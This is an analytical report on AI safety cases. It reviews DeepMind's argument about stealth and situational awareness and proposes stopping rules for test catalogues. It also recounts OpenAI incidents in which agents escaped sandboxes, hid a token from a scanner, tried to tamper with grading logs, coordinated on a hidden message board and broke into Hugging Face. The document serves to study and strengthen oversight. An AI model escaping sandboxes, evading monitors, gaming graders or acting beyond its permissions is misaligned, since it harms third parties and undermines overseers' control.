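To check coverage, the reviewers drew up their own list of ways an AI could cause harm and found that several did not require stealth and situational awareness, the two abilities DeepMind had tested. In one example, an engineer gives a coding agent access to important systems, the agent changes a setting, and a colleague approves the change without seeing the danger. Under a normal variation in traffic, the new setting causes a cascading failure that takes down cloud services for hospitals, airlines and payment companies. Stealth and situational awareness would make this harm easier to cause, but the agent needs only the ability to write and change code.

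In another route, staff give an AI more and more of their work, check it less, and eventually stop understanding the systems they are responsible for. This can happen without any harmful intent.

DeepMind's main claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", does not mention scheming, so the two examples may count against it even though neither involves scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had worded the claim broadly on purpose, because it assumed human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If so, the claim covers accidents and the catalogue has a gap. Narrowing the claim to scheming would close much of the gap.

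Some routes remain open to a scheming model even under the narrower claim. It could carry out a series of steps that each look harmless, or submit more code than people can review carefully. In both cases, the way the company uses the model helps hide what it does, so the model needs less skill at stealth. Similarly, instructions that describe the company's systems in detail give the model knowledge it would otherwise have to work out.

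DeepMind's argument requires a model to lack only one of the two abilities, but the reviewers want developers to show that it lacks both, because either half of the first premise could be wrong. For example, if awareness turned out to be unnecessary because the instructions supply the information, a safety case based on low awareness would fail unless it had also established low stealth.

### Whether two accidents refute the premise

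The reviewers support their objection with two real failures. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, ordinary controls let a faulty change through without anyone needing exceptional stealth.

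DeepMind's safety case states that people under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm". As worded, this is false under the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which includes the CrowdStrike failure. That definition sets the threshold at $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident. Knight Capital's loss falls below that threshold, so it would contradict the claim only if the threshold were lower.

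The safety case does not define severe harm. In another 2025 paper, DeepMind described it as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. DeepMind could therefore say that a costly computer failure does not qualify. That reply would protect the premise, but nobody can test the premise until DeepMind defines severe harm.

The accidents are weaker evidence against the narrower premise that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm *deliberately*. Very few of the vast number of changes companies make cause a disaster, so a saboteur cannot rely on chance and has to know which flaw will do serious damage.

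They do weaken that premise. A reviewer who misses an honest mistake would also miss the same mistake made on purpose. And if colleagues treat each flaw they catch as an honest mistake, the saboteur can keep trying. If code review catches 95 per cent of dangerous flaws, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts gets through is 64 per cent. Looking like a careless colleague may take much less skill than passing the stealth tests.

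The reviewers mention only in passing a closer comparison, the trader at the French bank Société Générale whose hidden, unauthorised bets cost it about €4.9 billion in 2008. He acted deliberately and under ordinary oversight. The reviewers attribute such cases to failures of oversight, but DeepMind could answer that a person who deceives a bank on that scale is unusually good at deception.

If a $2 billion failure counts as severe, the accidents therefore refute the broad premise, but they leave the narrow one unproven. A direct test would be more informative than further analogies. A developer could take a model whose stealth ability is known to be modest, have it submit harmless but detectable flaws to the developer's real code reviewers without telling them when, and count how many flaws they miss.

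### Evidence that consists of a label

DeepMind labelled the evidence for its awareness requirement "expert consensus" and cited two sources, a 2022 report by Ajeya Cotra and a paper by Richard Ngo and colleagues. The reviewers checked both and found that they support the idea that a model needs some awareness to scheme deliberately, but don't establish how much. The sources therefore don't support "basic" awareness as the right threshold. Ngo and colleagues also describe ways for AI to go wrong that require no awareness.

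The label for the statement about human oversight was "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found only a short paragraph supporting the statement, which they call an intuitive analogy, and no formal threat modelling, worked examples, case studies or data. They accept that DeepMind's accounts of the three kinds of sabotage are a useful starting point, but the accounts are informal and include no argument that the list is complete.

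Google later cited the paper as the source of its threat modelling for Gemini 3 Pro. A reader who sees only that citation may assume it is backed by a more detailed analysis than the reviewers could find. A reviewer should therefore read the cited sources as well as the argument, even though this is slow.

### What DeepMind had already acknowledged

The reviewers list 20 defeaters and mark 10 that DeepMind had already pointed out. DeepMind had written that an AI may act faster than its overseers, get more opportunities to do harm than an employee, and have narrow skills that people can't follow. It had also acknowledged that companies have financial reasons to weaken oversight, that its tests may be too hard or too specific, that its human baselines were few and noisy, and that a model might underperform on purpose. The reviewers object that DeepMind left these defeaters unresolved, without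 estimating the risk from each or explaining why that risk was acceptable.

DeepMind also published the tests, so that other researchers can run them on other models or look for flaws. The reviewers praise this and describe the safety case as unusually explicit about its structure. They would have found less to criticise in a vaguer document, so the number of objections is a poor measure of how DeepMind compares with other developers.

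The criticism also depends on the safety case's purpose. The reviewers judged it as a document supporting a release, but could not tell whether DeepMind had used it that way or meant it as research. Google cited the safety case when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro and used the test results to conclude that the model had not reached the critical level. But the September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, describes its misalignment levels as exploratory and "intended for illustration only", and gives no explicit criteria for accepting the risk.

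The tests seem to have informed the published assessment, but apparently a failed test could not have stopped a release. The paper is a useful first attempt as research, with clearly stated weaknesses, but it would have been inadequate as the main basis for deploying a model across Google. The reviewers could not find out whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind or across the whole of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees.

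### What has changed since

DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply to the review. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, a few days before the review, partly meets two of the review's objections. It adds a "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness, below the critical levels, and sets conditions for accepting the risk from a model that reaches it. Google must judge that its security is adequate. For external releases and high-risk internal uses, it must also judge either that its safeguards are adequate or that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. The test results can therefore now affect a decision, and tendencies count as well as abilities. The framework's general procedure still calls for a safety case only at the critical levels.

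Google has continued to run the tests. Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of the 11 awareness tests and 1 of 4 stealth tests, according to Google's November 2025 report, though the report elsewhere describes five stealth tests. Google reported gains in this area for Gemini 3.1 Pro but judged the model too inconsistent to qualify. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google gave no details. Nobody outside Google can repeat the analysis that reduced the eleven awareness tests to three without results for each test.

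Separate research has begun to fill the gap in evidence about the models' tendency to scheme. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 per cent of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8 per cent when the automated tester was trying to provoke them. It also reports notably more reasoning related to scheming in Gemini 3 than in Gemini 2.5. These findings do not contradict the safety case, which assumes the worst about the model's goals, but they make it more important that the argument about abilities is sound.

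Critics have also questioned the choice of abilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) praises Google for dividing loss of control into measurable parts but asks for more justification of its focus on instrumental reasoning, the category that includes stealth and awareness.

The review's lead author has since tried to use the safety case. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) invented a company that builds robots to work alongside people and wants to use Gemini 2.5 to write some of its code. Over 12 weeks, team members played the company's safety experts and its decision-maker. They hoped to include DeepMind's safety case for the model in their own, as engineers do with the safety case for a component they buy. However, they had serious doubts about its relevance and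 found defeaters they could not resolve.

The team then limited the proposal to a coding agent for product developers and added controls to the development process. Even so, it did not reach a decision to deploy and considered only whether to invest in more controls and evidence. The exercise was a role-play led by someone who had already criticised the safety case, so it is not independent confirmation. It does illustrate that when the deployment is left undefined, a customer cannot tell whether the argument applies to its own use.

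### A checklist for another safety case

A reviewer could apply the same scrutiny to a different safety case by working through these questions in order:

1. **Decision.** What will the developer do on the strength of this safety case, and which test result would change its mind?
2. **Claim.** How much harm counts as severe? Does the claim cover the model alone or the model with its tools, memory and supervisors, and who will use it?
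3. **Routes.** Write a list of routes to harm before reading the developer's. Can any of them succeed without the abilities that the tests measure?
4. **Premises.** Read the source behind each premise. Does it support the exact wording, including any threshold?
5. **Variety.** Group the tests by what the model has to do. How many kinds are there, and how did the model do on each?
6. **Failures.** For each failed test, what else could explain the failure besides a lack of the ability?
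7. **Thresholds.** Who set them, on what grounds, and how many people are in the human baseline?
8. **Open doubts.** Which defeaters remain, how large is the risk from each, and who accepted it?

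## Deciding that the catalogue is sufficient and keeping it current

A developer can always write another scenario, so it needs a rule for when to stop. Without one, testing tends to end when the release date arrives. A stopping rule sets out what the catalogue must achieve before the developer may rely on it, and what happens if it falls short. The developer should set the rule before anyone sees the results.

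### Setting a stopping rule

The catalogue should have to meet every requirement in the rule, because an average would let a strong result on one hide a failure on another.

The required coverage should depend on severity. A developer might require scenarios for every severe combination of means and target but for only 80 per cent of the rest. If it set a single overall percentage, it could make up for an untested attack on a water plant by adding scenarios about nuisance emails.

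The rule also needs a limit on how much the catalogue may be missing. For accidents, the limit should apply to the upper end of the Good-Turing estimate. For misuse, the developer can ask a new team for its own list of routes to harm and limit how many of them may be missing from the catalogue.

Each scenario has to meet a minimum standard of relevance, such as eight of ten experts calling it essential. A scenario below the standard should not count towards coverage, so the developer has to check relevance before measuring coverage.

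Some doubt will remain, and a named person should accept it in writing. That person needs the authority to refuse, and their bonus should not depend on the release. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), guidance from an industry body of AI companies, recommends separating the assessment team from the development team and making clear who is accountable for decisions. A committee can advise, but one person should sign, because each member of a large group could assume that another had read the dissents.

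The numbers in such a rule are partly arbitrary, and a developer that picks its own is choosing the standard it will be judged by. Touzet and colleagues describe an alternative in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with tolerance thresholds set in advance. They leave the choice of threshold to policymakers.

Another approach is to require that the new system be no worse than an existing one. In automated driving, a "positive risk balance" means that the automated car causes fewer injuries and deaths than a human-driven one. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar comparison, in which a developer shows that its new model is broadly weaker than one already judged safe. If the developer can't show this, it tests the model for specific skills that attackers lack, and if the model has them, the developer simulates large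 parts of the attack. Comparing the new model with an earlier one saves work, but any mistake in the earlier judgement carries over, and a model that is weaker overall may still be better at one dangerous skill.

### Applying the rule to one catalogue

Suppose the developer of the hacking exercises has expanded its catalogue to 20 combinations of means and target, and classes 8 of them as severe.

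| Requirement | Threshold | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of severe combinations | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | Yes |
| Coverage of other combinations | 80% | 10 of 12 (83%) | Yes |
| Severe combinations with scenarios that experts call essential | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | No |
| New routes among 20 listed by a new team | At most 1 | 3 | No |
| Capable models that wrongly give a reassuring result | At most 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 | Yes |
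| Grading errors in 200 results that people recheck | At most 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Named person accepts the remaining doubt | Signed | Unsigned | No |

The catalogue includes 18 of the 20 combinations, so the developer could truthfully report 90 per cent coverage. But experts rejected the scenarios for phishing against a water company because the simulated employees report every email they receive. Nobody could succeed against such employees, so a model's failure is no evidence that it is safe. Without those scenarios, the catalogue covers 7 of the 8 severe combinations.

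The new team's three routes also have to go on the list. If two are severe and all three are new combinations, the catalogue covers 7 of 10 severe combinations and 10 of 13 others. Coverage of the others is 77 per cent, so the catalogue now also fails a requirement it had met. Total coverage has fallen from 90 to 74 per cent, although the developer knows more than before.

The developer can write the missing scenarios, narrow the claim or restrict the release. For instance, if a new route needs an agent that can send email, the developer could withhold the email tool, but would then have to show that users can't connect one themselves. The developer should not lower the thresholds, and the named person should not sign until the requirements are met.

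Meeting a threshold still leaves the error rate uncertain. One wrong result from 20 capable models suggests an error rate of 5 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval reaches about 25 per cent. The person who signs off should see both figures.

### What rules and standards require

Rules for automated driving are further developed than those for frontier AI. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes the approach that a United Nations working party is developing for approving automated vehicles. The approach has five pillars: simulation, track tests, tests on public roads, an audit of the manufacturer's procedures, and monitoring of vehicles in use. The working party does not supply the methods or tools to carry it out.

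The requirements in UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, vary in strictness. Some, such as the following distance, are numerical, so a test can show a pass or a fail. Others are general, such as the duty not to cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. For that duty, the manufacturer has to argue which collisions are foreseeable and show that the car avoids them. For a few "soft" requirements, such as keeping the car stable in its lane, the regulation doesn't specify how to judge the result.

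The European Union's regulation on approving automated driving systems forbids "unreasonable risk" and compares the system with a competent and careful human driver. A note to the regulation gives an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system meets this figure would take about 30 million hours of driving without a death, if driving were the only evidence. Op den Camp and de Gelder report a pilot method for measuring competent driving, in which expert assessors rate human drivers, but so far the method covers only keeping a distance on motorways.

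ISO 21448 covers harm from a system that works as designed but not well enough. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, explain that the standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known or unknown and safe or unsafe. The developer has to verify that the system handles known hazards, then search for unknown ones, for example with randomised simulation. The remaining risk must be below an acceptable level. Of two related standards, ISO 34502 covers scenario-based safety evaluation and ISO 34505 covers turning scenarios into test cases.

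Companies that provide general-purpose AI can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show how they meet their duties under the AI Act. According to Touzet and colleagues, the Code explicitly calls on signatories to model systemic risks. It also calls for evaluations with high external validity, meaning that the results are a fair guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. External validity is close to what earlier sections call relevance and predictive validity, but the Code does not specify how much of either is enough.

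In its later report on cyber risk, the Frontier Model Forum recommends judging a model on the cumulative evidence from several evaluations but concedes that nobody yet knows which combination is needed.

| Text | Binding? | Does it give a number? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Yes, in countries that apply it | For some behaviour, such as following distance |
| EU regulation on automated driving | Yes | An indicative death rate |
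| ISO driving standards | No, unless a law or contract adopts them | ISO 21448 leaves the acceptable risk open |
| EU Code of Practice | No, though the AI Act's duties are | Not for relevance or coverage |
| Frontier Model Forum guidance | No | No |

A frontier AI developer therefore has to write most of its own stopping rule, but regulators could help without setting every number. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe "acceptable means of compliance", procedures that an authority recognises in advance as a way to meet a rule. A manufacturer may use a different procedure if it demonstrates equivalent safety. An AI regulator could recognise a way of validating scenarios on the same terms, which would suit a field whose methods change every few months.

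### Validating the tools

Op den Camp and de Gelder write that test results have value as evidence only if the developer has also validated the tools that produced them. They list the scenario database and the software that selects from it, the tools that generate test scenarios, the test track equipment, and the simulator with all its models. They do not specify how to validate each one. Most of these tools have counterparts in tests of language models.

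The catalogue should contain only tasks that can be solved. Before July 2026, ExploitGym's creators had warned that some of its 898 exercises in exploiting software flaws might be impossible. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* confirms that no model has solved 198 of them. Some of the 198 may only be very hard. But if all were impossible, a model that solved 350 exercises would score 39 per cent on the full set and 50 per cent on the solvable ones. A developer who treats full-set scores below 45 per cent as safe would wrongly call the model safe. To prevent this, someone should solve each exercise at least once before it enters the catalogue.

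The scenario generator should produce a fair range of situations. The developer can compare a sample of its output with real incidents and with scenarios that people wrote separately.

An AI agent's simulator is the sandbox in which it works. Real and simulated sessions should be hard to tell apart, as in OpenAI's replays. The sandbox also has to contain the agent, a requirement that driving simulators don't have. Testers should attack the sandbox themselves before running a capable model in it.

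The automated grader has to withstand attempts to deceive it. Greenblatt (2026) reports that agents working on ExploitGym found a universal cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it, including by trying to tamper with logs. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. A developer should therefore test the grader with planted cheats as well as honest successes and failures, and repeat these tests whenever it changes the grader, because the change may alter a model's score even if the model is the same.

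### What should reopen the catalogue

A decision that the catalogue is sufficient applies to one model, used in a stated way by stated people. The developer should list in advance the changes that would invalidate that decision.

| Change | What to redo |
|---|---|
| New model | Run the whole catalogue, and look again at routes that the old model was too weak to use |
| New tools or permissions | Extend the risk models to everything the tools can reach, then fill the new combinations |
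| New class of user | Replace the human baselines and thresholds, and ask which routes these users could complete |
| Incident that fits no scenario | Find the cause, add scenarios for it and its close relatives, and estimate again what is missing |

Small changes can have large effects on coverage. If the developer in the example gave its chat model an email tool, each of the original 20 combinations would exist with and without the tool, making 40. The 18 it had tested would then be 45 per cent of the total.

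The Frontier Model Forum recommends updating threat models with new incident reports, threat intelligence and research. A developer can't repeat months of work after every report, so it needs a test for which incidents justify reopening the catalogue. It can use the earlier definition of a new failure. The developer should reopen the catalogue if existing safeguards would not have stopped the incident, even if nobody was harmed.

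OpenAI followed most of this procedure in the first half of 2026. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods, which staff used under monitoring. The model misbehaved in ways that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. When it was told to post some results only on Slack, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted them on GitHub as well, because the benchmark's instructions said to. In another task, it split a login token in two so that a security scanner would not recognise it.

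OpenAI paused access, built evaluations from these failures, retrained the model, and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions instead of single actions. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI restored limited access after judging that all the misbehaviour they missed was minor.

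That judgement looks too lenient for at least one of the misses. The model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on the machine, and this did no damage only because the command timed out. When deciding whether to reopen a catalogue, a developer should rate an incident by what the model tried to do, because a similar attempt could cause harm next time.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

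In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. It had switched off some safeguards for the test and confined each agent to a sandbox. From 8 July, agents reached the internet by exploiting a flaw in the service that supplied their software packages. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold solutions to their exercises, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its production systems. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July. METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, all meant to be isolated, had been communicating through an improvised message board.

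ExploitGym measures a model's ability to exploit software flaws. A catalogue could include every kind of flaw without showing whether a model will attack systems outside the exercise, because that depends on the model's behaviour as well as its ability.

OpenAI's published lessons and plan of action mention no earlier scenario, its own or anyone else's, that covered the intrusion. After the intrusion, OpenAI created an evaluation of whether models compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, which suggests that it had no such evaluation before. But parts of the behaviour were familiar. The long-running model had already escaped a sandbox and tried to recover other systems' private solutions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic had reported agents escaping sandboxes to cheat, and METR had documented dozens more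 incidents across the major AI companies.

OpenAI attributes the intrusion to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. A catalogue that covered only pairs of factors could have missed this combination of three. The factors were linked, since the 198 unsolved exercises made up 22 per cent of the set but 93 per cent of those discussed on the message board. The claim that the combination was rare is less convincing, because the unsolved exercises were a permanent part of the test and agents had been leaving each other messages since May.

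OpenAI also had at least three occasions to reopen its catalogue before the intrusion:

- **26 May.** Agents used a flaw in the package service to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June.** A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board and a way into the network. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
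- **5 July.** Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the package service. OpenAI blocked the known routes and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

Any of these incidents would have reopened the catalogue under the test suggested above, and the first occurred more than six weeks before the intrusion. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. It also says the leaders responsible for incident response did not appreciate the importance of the message board in early July. In effect, whoever was on call accepted the remaining doubt. A stopping rule should therefore name the person who may accept it.

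OpenAI has since made or announced several changes to its testing. It will evaluate models throughout their development, including those it does not plan to release. It is adding tests for unauthorised actions, deception and ignored boundaries, and for how agents respond to messages from unverified sources. Audits will look for kinds of misbehaviour that no existing test covers. It is also defining which behaviour staff must escalate and who may halt a run.

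In early results, OpenAI found that models can become over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they run with the software and instructions it uses for its products. This supports a claim about the products, but the intrusion happened in tests without that software or those instructions. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. However, it expanded that monitoring after studying this incident, so a fairer test would use incidents the monitoring's designers had not seen.

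The independent review does not cover the events of May, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's account of them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, worked at OpenAI for six days and list their dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July only. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings.

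### Requiring a safety case before training continues

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for completing tasks) while it gathered more evidence of alignment. In September, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs continue.

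The July intrusion supports this. The research model behind most of it was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a safety case written for a release would not have covered it. OpenAI also later found that, during one training run that contributed to the model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply. Tests partway through training could have revealed both warning signs.

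Existing frameworks may not cover a prototype under test. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets Californian and EU requirements, applies to models deployed externally. It applies to internally deployed models only in some cases, for risks from circumventing oversight. It is unclear whether a prototype under test counts as deployed.

A safety case for continued training, unlike one for release, would claim that the model is safe to train and test inside the company until the next checkpoint, with the tools and network access it has there. This operating domain is smaller, so it is easier to cover. But the model changes between checkpoints, so the developer needs a safety margin, as with DeepMind's alert threshold. Frequent testing would also use up held-out scenarios, so each checkpoint would need a fresh set.

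The requirement will have little effect if the company that wants to continue the run also writes the safety case, judges it and can revise the threshold. An outside reviewer would need to know in advance which failed scenario stops the run and who has the authority to restart it.
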